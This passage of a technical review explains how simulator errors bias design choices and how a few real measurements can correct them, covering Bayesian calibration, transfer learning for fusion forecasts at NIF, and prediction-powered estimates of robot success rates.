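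| Model | Score before review | Score after review | Right when the recommendation was valid | Right when it was invalid | Choices corrected in review | New errors in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 95% | 92% | 99% | 14 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 79% | 86% | 79% | 93% | 14 | 1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 59% | 67% | 77% | 56% | 23 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 63% | 87% | 39% | 31 | 10 |
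| GPT-5.6 Terra | 51% | 52% | 83% | 22% | 17 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50% | 49% | 99% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

The review helped the two best models mainly by restoring good recommendations that they had rejected. GPT-5.6 Terra became more sceptical but not much better at judging when scepticism was right. Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to check the simulator's code before answering had a similar effect. Sol identified the fault in 166 of 174 answers, up from 112, but its correct answers rose only from 110 to 119 because it also rejected more valid recommendations.

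Across all the models, about a quarter of the answers that identified the fault still chose the wrong design. For the eight models with the necessary measurements, Hwang and colleagues compared these choices with the best design in the original simulator. The slowest requests typically took 24% longer when a model kept an invalid recommendation and 14% longer when it abandoned a valid one.

The study tests a single decision between fixed designs. It doesn't test a long search, which could find faults that nobody inserted. It also treats the original simulator as the truth. The scores show that GPT-6 Astra can judge seven known kinds of fault in one kind of simulator, but they don't show whether its choices would be fastest on real machines.

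### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to rerun the best candidates in a more accurate simulation and report the new scores, but researchers often skip this because it takes too much computation. In *How well do generative models solve inverse problems?*, Krüger, Materne and colleagues (2026) compared four methods for designing gas turbine combustors. Simulating one design took about 96 processor-core hours. One of their tests generated 135,000 designs per method, which would have taken about 13 million core hours per method to simulate, so they scored the designs with surrogate models.

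The best method missed its fuel-mixing targets by an average of 0.0029, but the surrogate differed from the simulator by an average of 0.0131. The designs therefore probably miss their targets by several times more in the simulator than reported. Checking 20 designs in the simulator would have taken about 1,920 core hours. Rerunning designs in a second simulation doesn't remove errors that both simulations share, and choosing the best of 20 new scores brings back a bias of about 1.9 times the second simulation's typical error.

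Another defence is to penalise uncertainty by training several surrogates and subtracting a multiple of their disagreement from each design's score. This penalty keeps the search near the training data, so the search may reject unusual designs that are really better. The penalty also misses any error that all the surrogates share.

Shrinking the winner's apparent lead by the factor $h^2$ gives a more realistic forecast, but it can't change which candidate is chosen if all are equally uncertain. *Valuing Winners* (2026) therefore treats predicting how the chosen option will perform and choosing the best option as separate goals.

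Designers can also require a result to hold in a second simulation code, as in the cross-simulator tests of surrogates. The docking researchers rescored their top molecules with other methods. In past data for nine proteins, this lowered the rank of high-ranking molecules that don't bind while mostly sparing those that do. The results of Di Gianluca and colleagues allow a similar check because 31 of their 34 compounds appear in more than one database.

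| What the databases predict | Compounds | Formed |
|---|---|---|
| Stable in every database that lists it | 13 | 6 |
| Stable in one, unstable in another | 14 | 2 |
| Unstable in every database that lists it | 4 | 0 |

Requiring agreement would have roughly doubled the success rate, from 8 in 34 to 6 in 13, and kept all three new compounds, but it would have lost two known compounds that did form. Seven of the 13 still failed, partly because all the databases use DFT and leave out disorder. Di Gianluca and colleagues suggest stricter filters, including a low predicted chance of disorder and a crystal whose vibrations are stable. Eight of the 11 compounds that pass these filters formed, and none of the other 23 did. But they chose the filters using these same 34 results, so the success rate on new compounds will probably be lower.

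Dann and colleagues try to repair the simulator itself. They look for the learned simulator $\widehat M$ that solves

$$\min_{\widehat M}\,\max_{\pi}\,\left|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\widehat M)\right|,$$

where $V_\pi(M)$ is the total reward that policy $\pi$ earns in the original environment $M$. The simulator should be accurate even for the policy whose reward it gets most wrong. In practice, they reward a second policy for reaching situations where the simulator's predictions are worst, collect data there, retrain the simulator and repeat.

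In five control tasks, this reduced the error in the most sensitive situations, such as a foot hitting the ground, by factors of 1.55 to 2.20. The average error fell in four tasks but rose from 0.055 to 0.076 in the pendulum task, where the simulator became less accurate in easy situations. In the four-task test where most of the standard method's policies failed, policies trained inside the new simulators earned close to the best possible reward in all four tasks.

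The method needed a million steps in the original environment for each task. A robot taking 20 steps a second would have to move for about 14 hours, and the policy would keep steering it towards situations that the simulator predicts worst. The method is impractical for aircraft wings because each new shape would need a new wind tunnel model. The original environment in these experiments was also a simulator, the physics engine MuJoCo, so policies could still exploit MuJoCo's faults.

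The last defence is to hold back some real tests from the search. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) applies this idea to a search for better instructions for a language model. Picking and scoring a candidate on the same test inflates its score, so the study picked the best candidate on half of the test and scored it on the other half. Its apparent advantage over the candidate the search had chosen then disappeared.

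Splitting simulated results in this way doesn't remove the simulator's bias, because the same error favours the winner in both halves. The held-back tests need to be real measurements. But if engineers respond to a disappointing measurement by changing the design and measuring again until the result improves, the measurements become part of the search, and the best of them is biased too.

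## How can a few real measurements correct a model trained on simulations?

More simulated data would repeat the simulator's errors, so only real measurements can correct them, and engineers rarely have many. A few dozen are usually too few to train a network from scratch, but they may be enough to estimate the simulator's error, because that error is often a simpler function of the inputs than the system's whole behaviour.

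### Adding the error to the equation

Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, gave statisticians a standard way to do this. "Calibration" in their title means parameter tuning. For a measurement $z_i$ taken under conditions $x_i$, they write

$$z_i = \rho\,\eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + e_i.$$

Here $\eta(x_i, \theta)$ is the simulator's output with its adjustable parameters set to $\theta$, $\rho$ is a constant scale factor and $e_i$ is measurement noise. The discrepancy, $\delta$, is a function that gives the gap between the scaled simulator and the real system under any conditions. V&V 20's comparison error estimates that gap only at measured points.

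Nobody knows the formula for $\delta$, so Kennedy and O'Hagan treat it as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over smooth curves. Before any measurements, the curves are centred on zero. Each measurement lowers the probability of curves that pass far from the observed gap. Near the measurements, the probable curves almost coincide, so the correction is precise. Far from them, the curves spread out and their average returns to zero, so the prediction is close to the tuned simulator's output, with wide uncertainty.

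### A machine with friction

O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, a talk, explains the method with an example from a 2014 paper by Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan. A machine turns effort $x$ into work $y$. The simulator is $y = \beta x$, where $\beta$ is the machine's efficiency without losses. The true $\beta$ is 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to

$$\frac{0.65x}{1 + 0.05x}.$$

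Friction reduces the output by about 5% at $x = 1$ and 17% at $x = 4$. Suppose an engineer leaves out the discrepancy and fits $\beta$ to noisy measurements between $x = 0.1$ and $x = 4$. The table shows O'Hagan's results, and its last column gives the error in standard deviations.

| Measurements | Estimated $\beta$ | Standard deviation | Distance from the true 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 | 3.0 |
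| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 | 4.7 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 | 6.6 |

With more data, the engineer becomes more certain of the wrong answer. The fitted simulator then predicts 3.43 at $x = 6$, with a standard deviation of 0.07, but the real output is 3.00.

The efficiency estimate also depends on where the engineer measures. With 91 measurements between 2 and 6, it is 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.007. The machine's efficiency hasn't changed, so two estimates that disagree despite small standard deviations are a sign that the model is missing some physics. Fitting separate parts of the data is an easy way to check for this, if each part has enough measurements.

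O'Hagan's second example is an object that heats up in a hot medium and then cools as the medium cools. Again the simulator has slightly the wrong formula, and each fit uses 91 measurements. Fitting to measurements up to time 1 gives a peak temperature of 19.4, when the real peak is 12.2. Fitting to measurements up to time 4, which include the peak, gives 11.9. But this tuning makes the peak more accurate by moving a physical parameter, the initial heating rate, further from its true value. It estimates the rate as 12.8 instead of 10, the worst estimate of any fit.

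This may be acceptable for a parameter that exists only to improve the fit, such as some constants in a turbulence model. It is a problem if someone wants to know the parameter's true value or plans to use it under other conditions.

### Why the discrepancy term is not a full cure

When Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan add a Gaussian-process discrepancy term to the friction example, predictions between the measurements are good and improve with more data. The estimate of $\beta$ becomes much more uncertain and no longer converges to a wrong value, but it still misses the true value of 0.65.

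The reason is that the data can't separate the parameter from the discrepancy. For any value of $\beta$, some curve $\delta$ makes up the difference exactly. The table works this out for two values, leaving out the scale factor $\rho$, as O'Hagan does. (In this example $\rho$ and $\beta$ appear only as a product, so no data could separate them either.)

| Effort $x$ | Real output | Simulator, $\beta = 0.65$ | Discrepancy needed | Simulator, $\beta = 0.57$ | Discrepancy needed |
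|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.65 | −0.03 | 0.57 | +0.05 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.30 | −0.12 | 1.14 | +0.04 |
| 4 | 2.17 | 2.60 | −0.43 | 2.28 | −0.11 |
| 20 | 6.50 | 13.00 | −6.50 | 11.40 | −4.90 |

Both pairs fit perfect measurements up to $x = 4$ equally well, so even unlimited data in that range would not identify the parameter. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. A Gaussian process centred on zero gives more probability to small corrections, so it favours the wrong value, $\beta = 0.57$. The estimated discrepancy returns to zero far from the data, so at $x = 20$ the two versions predict 11.4 and 13.0, while the real output is 6.5.

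*Learning model discrepancy* (Gardner, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) defines the discrepancy as the mismatch that remains when the simulator has its true parameter values. Nobody knows those values, so the definition doesn't help to find the discrepancy from data.

Knowledge of the physics can help. Friction should have almost no effect on the machine at very low effort and take a growing share of the output as effort increases. O'Hagan therefore requires the discrepancy to start at zero with zero slope and to be falling at $x = 0.5$ and $x = 1.5$. This rules out $\beta = 0.57$, which needs a positive correction at $x = 1$. To predict far beyond the data, an engineer would also need to know how the discrepancy behaves there, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging". Kirsch and colleagues' regression for an airfoil's validation error has the same limit.

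### Retraining a network on experiments

Neural networks can also combine the two kinds of data, through transfer learning. Researchers first train a network on a large set of simulations, then continue training part of it on a few experiments. They usually freeze the early layers, which hold most of what the network learned from the simulations, because a few dozen experiments can't determine thousands of weights.

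*Transfer learning to model inertial confinement fusion experiments* (Humbird, Peterson and McClarren, 2018) proposes retraining part of a simulation-trained network on real measurements, as an alternative to Kennedy and O'Hagan's method. In inertial confinement fusion, lasers compress a tiny capsule of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, until the nuclei fuse. Humbird and colleagues trained networks on 30,000 quick simulations that varied nine features of the laser pulse and the capsule. They then froze three layers and retrained the other two on experiments from the Omega laser facility. They had only 23 experiments, so they retrained each network on 20 and tested it on the other three.

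Another test of the method used a problem with a known answer. The formula $xe^{ax}$ served as the experiment, $x + ax^2$ as the better simulator, and $x$ as the cruder one. A score of 1 means perfect predictions.

| Training data | Score against the "experiment" |
|---|---|
| 100 experiments | 0.994 |
| 100 runs of the better simulator, then 25 experiments | 0.994 |
| 100 runs of the cruder simulator, then 25 experiments | 0.954 |
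| 100 runs of the cruder simulator, 50 of the better one, then 25 experiments | 0.981 |

With a good simulator, 25 experiments were as useful as 100 without one. The cruder simulator ignores $a$, so training on its output did little to make the frozen layers keep information about $a$, which probably explains the lower score. The table doesn't include a network trained on only the 25 experiments, so we can't tell from it whether the cruder simulator helped at all.

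Retraining doesn't remove the identifiability problem. Many sets of weights fit 20 experiments but give different predictions elsewhere. The set that training finds depends on the starting weights and on how much of the network is frozen. These choices play the role of the assumptions about $\delta$ in Kennedy and O'Hagan's method, but they are harder to examine because they have no physical meaning.

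### Correcting outputs instead of designs

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has a harder version of the problem. Its designs differ in so many ways that it is hard to find more than a dozen experiments within any ten-dimensional range of designs. In *Cognitive simulation models for inertial confinement fusion*, Humbird, Peterson and colleagues (2021) noticed that the outcomes were much more alike than the designs, so they built a network that takes seven simulated outputs, such as the fuel temperature and the number of neutrons, and predicts the measured ones.

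The researchers first trained the network on 160,000 simulations to compress the seven outputs into five numbers and reconstruct the outputs from them, which taught it how the outputs vary together. They then retrained its last two layers on past experiments, called shots, each paired with a simulation of it. They held out the seven most recent of their 47 shots for testing. The table shows average errors after retraining on 20 shots.

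| Output | Simulation alone | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Time of peak fusion | 9% | 4% |
| Duration of fusion | 50% | 14% |
| Deuterium–tritium neutrons (logarithm) | 73% | 3% |
| Deuterium–tritium fuel temperature | 200% | 7% |
| Deuterium–deuterium neutrons (logarithm) | 87% | 7% |
| Deuterium–deuterium fuel temperature | 300% | 7% |
| Neutrons that scatter on the way out | 14% | 8% |

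Testing on the latest shots imitates real use fairly well, but the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The simulations used the least computation of those available. They were one-dimensional models of the hohlraum, the small metal cylinder that surrounds the capsule and turns laser light into X-rays. The neutron errors are percentages of the logarithm of the neutron count, so a 3% error doesn't mean the count is off by 3%. Because the shots had similar outcomes, predicting the average of past shots might also have scored well, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

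The correction also depends only on the simulated outputs, so two designs with the same simulated outputs get the same correction, even if the simulator is wrong about them for different reasons.

### When pretraining misleads

Training on simulations sometimes makes a network worse at a new task, which researchers call negative transfer. Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) found a case in cosmology, reported in *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*. They trained networks on 22,000 simulated universes that follow the standard model of cosmology and have massless neutrinos, to estimate five parameters of each universe, including $\sigma_8$, the clumpiness of its matter. They then retrained the networks on a much smaller set of universes in which neutrinos have mass, to estimate that mass as well.

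One version of the networks received the power spectrum, which measures how strongly matter clusters at each scale. Pretraining let these networks reach a given total error with almost ten times fewer of the new simulations. Another version received the marked power spectrum, which weights regions by their density and is much more sensitive to neutrino mass and $\sigma_8$. Pretraining still reduced the total error, but it worsened the estimates of $\sigma_8$ and neutrino mass.

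Massive neutrinos move too fast to clump easily, so they smooth out structure, which looks similar to the effect of a lower $\sigma_8$. Neutrinos had no mass during pretraining, so the networks learned to link all such smoothing to $\sigma_8$, and retraining had to undo part of that link. The friction example fails similarly, because the fit lowers the efficiency to account for friction that the simulator leaves out.

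The damage depended on the network's design. The best version had a spare output, unused in pretraining, that later estimated the new quantity. Freezing all the pretrained weights and adding a new trainable part worked about as well as the other methods with fewer than 100 new simulations, but with plenty of them it gave worse results than no pretraining, even in total error. The Omega and NIF networks had only about 20 experiments for retraining, so freezing most of their weights was probably sensible, but it also limits how much new physics they can learn.

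Pretraining on imperfect simulations can also work very well. In *FastPM* (2026), networks were trained first on a fast gravity code and then on CAMELS, the simulation collection used in the cross-simulator tests. They needed only 5% to 15% as many CAMELS runs to reach a fixed accuracy as they did without pretraining. The fast code contains no gas physics, yet pretraining on it still cut total computing about fivefold when the target simulations included gas. Leaving out gas probably changes how matter clusters in a way that doesn't closely resemble the effect of changing another setting.

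The "new" data in both cosmology studies also come from simulations. If Krishnaraj and colleagues had used real measurements of the sky, they could not have seen that two estimates got worse while the total improved.

### Why fusion simulations predicted too much

At NIF, 192 lasers heat the hohlraum, whose X-rays crush the capsule inside. The facility aimed for ignition, which by a National Academy of Sciences definition means producing more fusion energy than the lasers put in. According to *Analysis of NIF scaling using physics informed machine learning*, more than 120 shots with a frozen fuel layer over eight years all failed to ignite and produced far fewer neutrons than expected.

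In a March 2012 shot, the experiment produced $4.2 \times 10^{14}$ neutrons, almost 80 times fewer than the $3.3 \times 10^{16}$ in a simulation of a perfectly symmetric implosion. The comparison comes from a 2016 analysis by Clark and colleagues, reproduced in the slides *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023).

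Clark and colleagues then added imperfections to the simulation. In two dimensions, the thin membrane that holds the capsule reduced the yield 15-fold by itself, uneven X-rays about 8-fold and surface roughness 5-fold. A three-dimensional simulation with all of these gave $6.0 \times 10^{14}$ neutrons, only about 40% more than the real shot produced. Most of the overprediction therefore came from imperfections that the ideal simulation left out. But Clark and colleagues were explaining a shot whose result they already knew, and the designer of a new shot doesn't know what will go wrong with it.

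### How Livermore made its forecast

In August 2021, a shot released 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy from about 1.9 megajoules of laser light. Repeat shots with the same design showed that it was extremely sensitive to small differences in the capsule and the laser. Livermore's modelling team used these repeats to estimate how much real shots vary. The slides and a conference abstract, Kruse, Kur and colleagues' *Predicting N221204 observables from an ensemble of N210808 simulations*, describe the method:

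1. The team ran about 30,000 two-dimensional simulations of the 2021 capsule, varying eight inputs that stand for imperfections, such as uneven X-rays and capsule material mixing into the fuel.
2. They trained a surrogate on these runs, because the statistical fit needs about a million evaluations.
3. For each real shot, they found which combinations of imperfections would make the surrogate match the measured neutrons, temperature, shape and timing.
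4. They pooled these results into one probability distribution of imperfections.
5. They adjusted the distribution slightly for the new design, which had a thicker capsule and a 2.05-megajoule laser pulse. They ran a few dozen simulations of that design and retrained the surrogate on them.
6. They passed the distribution through the retrained surrogate and calculated how often the yield exceeded the laser energy.

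Step 5 uses transfer learning to adapt the surrogate from one simulated design to another. The team used the real measurements earlier, in the distribution of imperfections, so they corrected the simulator's inputs instead of its output.

The trade-off from the friction example also applies here. If the simulator leaves out a process that lowers the yield, the fit will account for it with extra unevenness or mixing. The forecast stays accurate only if the extra unevenness or mixing affects the new design as much as the missing process does. That assumption was safer here than it would be for a very different shot, because the new shot used only about 8% more laser energy than the old design. There was also little evidence on variation, since the slides list only three repeats alongside the record shot. Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues describe NIF experiments as sparse and "incompletely diagnosed"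 in *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments*.

The fusion shot on 5 December 2022 released 3.15 megajoules, about one and a half times the laser energy. Its designers relied on traditional methods and used machine learning only for predictions, according to FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment*.

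### Was the forecast 50% or 74%?

The abstract of *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) gives a probability of ignition "greater than 70%" and describes the prediction as made before the experiment. Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success* gives the paper's figure as 74%.

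Earlier sources put the predicted chance of ignition at about 50%. At the press conference eight days after the shot, Livermore's director, Kim Budil, said the predictions had given "a better than 50% chance". *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, dates the analysis to late November 2022 and gives 50.2%, compared with 17.3% for the 2021 design. Kruse and colleagues say approximately 50%, and a talk abstract from Imperial College London gives around 50% a week before the shot.

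Kelli Humbird, who leads Livermore's modelling group and co-authored the *Science* paper, told Gizmodo that later changes to the model's physics had raised the figure from 50% to 70%. The forecast that Livermore issued before the shot was therefore about 50%. The 74% comes from a model that the team improved after they knew the result, which the abstract does not make clear.

The higher figure is not a blind prediction, though the improvements may well be sound. The lower figure also changed slightly. The slides from November 2023 give 48% for the December shot and only 7% for the 2021 design.

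### How much one success can test

A single success says little about which of these probabilities was better. A forecaster who said 74% gave the outcome a probability of 0.74, and one who said 50% gave it 0.50. The success favours the first by

$$\frac{0.74}{0.50} \approx 1.5 \text{ to } 1.$$

Someone who had trusted the two forecasters equally should now put about 60% on the first. A failure would have favoured the second by 0.50 to 0.26, or about 1.9 to 1.

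Many shots would be needed to separate them clearly. If the true chance is 74%, the logarithm of the odds in favour of that forecaster grows on average by

$$0.74 \ln\frac{0.74}{0.50} + 0.26 \ln\frac{0.26}{0.50} \approx 0.12$$

per shot. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to a logarithm of about 3, so they would take about 25 shots of the same design. By the slides' count, NIF fires about ten full-scale fusion shots a year, and the designs keep changing.

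The success is better evidence against the simulator's users who expected nothing new. It favors a forecast of 50% over the 17.3% that the same method gave the 2021 design, by odds of about 2.9 to 1. The measured yield gives more information than success or failure alone. It fell in the upper part of the range covering the most probable 50% of outcomes in the team's forecast. A forecast with a very wide range would also have contained it, though, so this agreement needs repeating.

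Livermore has begun to check its model's predictions against later shots. Kustowski and colleagues' slides say that later shots with the 2.05-megajoule design "validated the predictions", while the abstract for the same talk says only that such shots "begin to form a validation set". The abstract's wording fits the evidence better. Humbird likewise said in Livermore's account that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model."

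The slides also give chances of ignition for three candidate designs that nobody had yet tested: 74%, 83% and 93%. The ranking could help the designers choose, but one success with the top-ranked design would support 93% over 83% by only about 1.1 to 1. The 93% is also likely to be too high, because it is the highest of three uncertain estimates (the winner's curse).

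## How can simulated and real tests be combined into one score?

The buyer of a robot arm may only want to know how often the arm will succeed, without needing a correction to each of a simulator's predictions. Testers can run the arm thousands of times in a simulator but may manage only a few dozen trials on hardware, because someone has to reset the scene and record the outcome each time. The real trials therefore estimate the arm's real success rate much less precisely than the simulated trials estimate its success rate in the simulator.

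A few dozen real trials are too few to settle most questions. Estimating a single success rate to within ten points takes about 100 real trials, according to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026). Distinguishing a robot that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 trials of each, according to another survey, *Physical AI* (2026).

### Prediction-powered inference

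Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a way to use both kinds of trial in 2023 and called it prediction-powered inference. Testers run $n$ trials both on the robot and in the simulator, starting from matching scenes, and $N$ more trials in the simulator alone. For paired trial $i$, let $Y_i$ be the real outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) and $f_i$ the simulated one. Let $\tilde f_j$ be the outcomes of the extra simulated trials. The estimated success rate is

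$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i),$$

the average simulated result plus the average gap between real and simulated results.

Suppose a robot succeeds in 70% of 10,000 simulated trials. In 50 paired trials, it succeeds 36 times in the simulator and 30 times on hardware, an average gap of −12 points. Adding that gap to the 70% gives a combined estimate of 58%. The real trials alone would have given 60%. The combined estimate is lower because the 50 paired scenes were slightly easier in simulation than the other 10,000, with a success rate of 72% instead of 70%.

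The estimate is right on average however biased the simulator is. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give its variance as

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma_f^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma_{Y-f}^2}{n},$$

where $\sigma_f^2$ is the variance of the simulated outcomes and $\sigma_{Y-f}^2$ is the variance of the paired gaps. More simulation shrinks only the part that contains $N$. The rest depends on how much the gap varies from trial to trial.

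With real trials alone, the variance is $\sigma_Y^2/n$. If the true success rate is 60%, $\sigma_Y^2$ is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. With 50 trials, the 95% interval extends

$$1.96\sqrt{0.24/50} \approx 0.136,$$

or about 14 points, on either side. Now add unlimited simulated trials, and suppose that the robot also succeeds 60% of the time in the simulator. If $\rho$ is the correlation between paired outcomes, the variance of the gaps is $2(1-\rho) \times 0.24$. At $\rho = 0.8$ this is 0.096, and the interval shrinks to about 9 points on either side, which would otherwise take 125 real trials. At $\rho = 0.5$ the variance is 0.24 again, so the simulator adds nothing. Below 0.5, it makes the estimate worse.

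| Correlation between paired outcomes | Paired trials with different outcomes | Plain estimator (points either side) | Weighted estimator (points either side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5% | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| 0.8 | 10% | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| 0.5 | 24% | 13.6 | 11.8 |
| 0.2 | 38% | 17.2 | 13.3 |
| 0 | 48% | 19.2 | 13.6 |

### Weighting the simulated part

The last column comes from a change that Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, made to avoid doing worse than real trials alone. They multiply the simulated part by a weight $\lambda$:

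$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \bar Y + \lambda\left(\bar{\tilde f} - \bar f\right),$$

where the bars mean averages. A weight of 1 gives the plain estimator, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight, so testers can choose the one with the smallest variance. With unlimited simulation, that weight is $\text{Cov}(Y,f)/\sigma_f^2$, which equals $\rho$ in the example above, and the variance becomes

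$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2(1-\rho^2)}{n}.$$

The variance of the combined score is never larger than the variance from real trials alone. As a rule of thumb, the simulator reduces the number of real trials needed by a fraction $\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real results. A correlation of 0.8 cuts them by 64%, and 0.5 by 25%.

In practice, testers don't know the best weight and have to estimate it from the same few pairs. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, the weighted estimator has lower variance than real trials alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, which is 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.35 for 10. Below that threshold, its variance can be up to about 2% higher with 50 pairs and 14% higher with 10. They also found that estimating the weight and the success rate from the same pairs tends to make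 intervals too narrow. Using each half of the pairs to choose the weight for the other half avoids this bias but raises the correlation needed.

### Sixty objects and a robot arm

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, applied the plain estimator to real hardware. They tested two policies on a Franka Panda arm that picked up objects and put them on a plate or in a box. One was a diffusion policy trained only to move a tomato, and the other was π₀, a general-purpose model fine-tuned on seven objects. An attempt earned partial credit for grasping the object and full credit for placing it correctly.

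The researchers collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a photograph. Each test used 60 paired trials, drawn at random from their hardware results, and 700 to 2,100 extra simulated objects from an existing library. For the diffusion policy, one trial was an object tried in five positions, so 60 trials meant 300 runs of the arm. They averaged many simulated runs from slightly different starting points to make the simulated result of each pair more predictive.

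| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of paired gaps | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

For the diffusion policy, the 90% interval was 16 points wide, compared with 18.7 points from real trials alone. The variance formula suggests a larger gain, because the gap between simulated and real scores has about half the variance of the real scores, which should save nearly half of the trials. Badithela and colleagues gave up some of that gain to get intervals that hold for small samples without assuming a bell curve. For each possible average score, their procedure makes imaginary bets that would break even on average if that score were true. It rejects the score if the bets multiply the stake tenfold,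 which happens at most 10% of the time when the score is true. The scores it doesn't reject form the 90% interval.

In the last row, π₀ succeeded almost every time, with an average score of 0.98. The few real failures were unrelated to the simulated ones, so the plain estimator would have needed about twice as many real trials to reach the same precision.

Nobody knows the true average score on the real arm, so the researchers couldn't check whether their intervals contained it. Instead, they tested the procedure in two other ways. In one, a simulator with different lighting stood in for the real world, and the average over 400 held-out scenes served as the true one. In the other, they generated artificial scores with a known average. Their intervals contained the true value at the stated rate in every setting. Control variates, a related method that other researchers had used to combine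 simulations with logged data from self-driving vehicles, gave intervals that missed the true value too often in some settings as the amount of simulated data grew. These checks support the statistics but can't show whether the real and simulated objects were comparable, which the method assumes.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulated results to place the bets. The better the simulator, the more bets win and the narrower the interval becomes. The interval is valid whichever simulators are used, and testers can stop as soon as it is narrow enough.

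### What the correction assumes

The corrected score applies only to the kinds of situations from which testers drew the real trials. If they test a kitchen robot only on objects that are easy to buy and clean, the score applies only to those objects, even if they add more simulated trials. Testers need to list the situations in which the system will be used and choose real trials from that list at random.

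The extra simulated trials must come from the same list, because any difference goes straight into the estimate. In the four-position π₀ test, the average simulated score was 0.820 on the paired objects and 0.772 on the extra ones. The average real score was 0.825, so the estimator gives

$$0.772 + (0.825 - 0.820) = 0.777,$$

almost five points below the real trials. If the 120 real objects happened to be slightly easier than typical kitchen objects, the method was right to lower the estimate. But the extra objects came from a different library of 3D models. If those models were harder to grasp for some artificial reason, the lower estimate is a mistake. The data can't distinguish the two, and Badithela and colleagues acknowledge that no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists yet.

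Paired real and simulated trials should match in everything that affects the outcome, including the starting position, the object and the random numbers the policy uses. A poor match lowers the correlation between their results and widens the interval, but the estimate remains unbiased if testers prepare all the simulated trials in the same way. If they build careful copies of the paired scenes and rough copies of the rest, the average gap in the pairs no longer applies to the rest.

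Matching simulated tests to real ones is harder for vehicles, because nobody can stage the same traffic twice. *X4Val* (2026) extends the method to simulated and other auxiliary data that have no matching real trial. Its case studies include using data from other places and from earlier versions of a policy.

The correction also requires real trials that weren't used to tune the simulator. Suppose an engineer adjusts friction and lighting until the simulator reproduces all 50 paired outcomes. Every gap is then zero, so the correction and its estimated variance are also zero. The method reports the raw simulated rate with almost no uncertainty, even though the simulator may have matched those trials partly by fitting chance results. The survey *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) makes the same point about real robot data in general, and adds that trials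 used to select a policy can't certify it. It also warns that testers must measure the correction again when the policy or the conditions change. A software update to a vehicle can therefore make old paired trials unusable for the correction.

### Ranking policies in a simulator

Many developers use a simulator only to choose between policies, and they judge it by whether its success rates rise and fall with the real ones. The usual measure is Pearson's $r$, which is 1 when the simulated and real rates lie on a rising straight line.

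The Shanghai survey reports a correlation of $r = 0.78$ for WorldGym, a video model that predicts what a robot's cameras would see after each action. A language model then judges whether the task succeeded. The figure does not come from the first version of the paper, *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), which compared success rates only with those in LIBERO, a conventional simulator. The project page for the final version, *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues), describes the correlation with real success as high but gives no number.

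Taken at face value, the correlation of 0.78 means the simulated rates account for about 61% of the variation in the real ones. The WorldGym test covers three policies on 17 tasks, according to *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), which repeats the test with other video models. Some of the correlation may therefore come from tasks that are easy both in the video model and on the robot, which doesn't help in choosing a policy.

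Other video models score higher. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports $r = 0.989$ against a leaderboard of real-robot results for eight policies, and *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the rates are right, because adding 20 points to every simulated rate, or halving them all, leaves $r$ unchanged. The line that best fits ProWorld's results is

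$$\text{simulated rate} = 0.82 \times \text{real rate} + 10.5 \text{ points},$$

so a policy that succeeds 10% of the time on the real robot would score about 19% in the model. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, therefore reports the average bias separately from the correlation.

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) tested five policies on the same 45 table layouts in a simulator and on a real low-cost arm. None of the policies had been trained on real data from his own set-up.

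| Policy | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent that hands grasping to Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π₀.₅ | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% |

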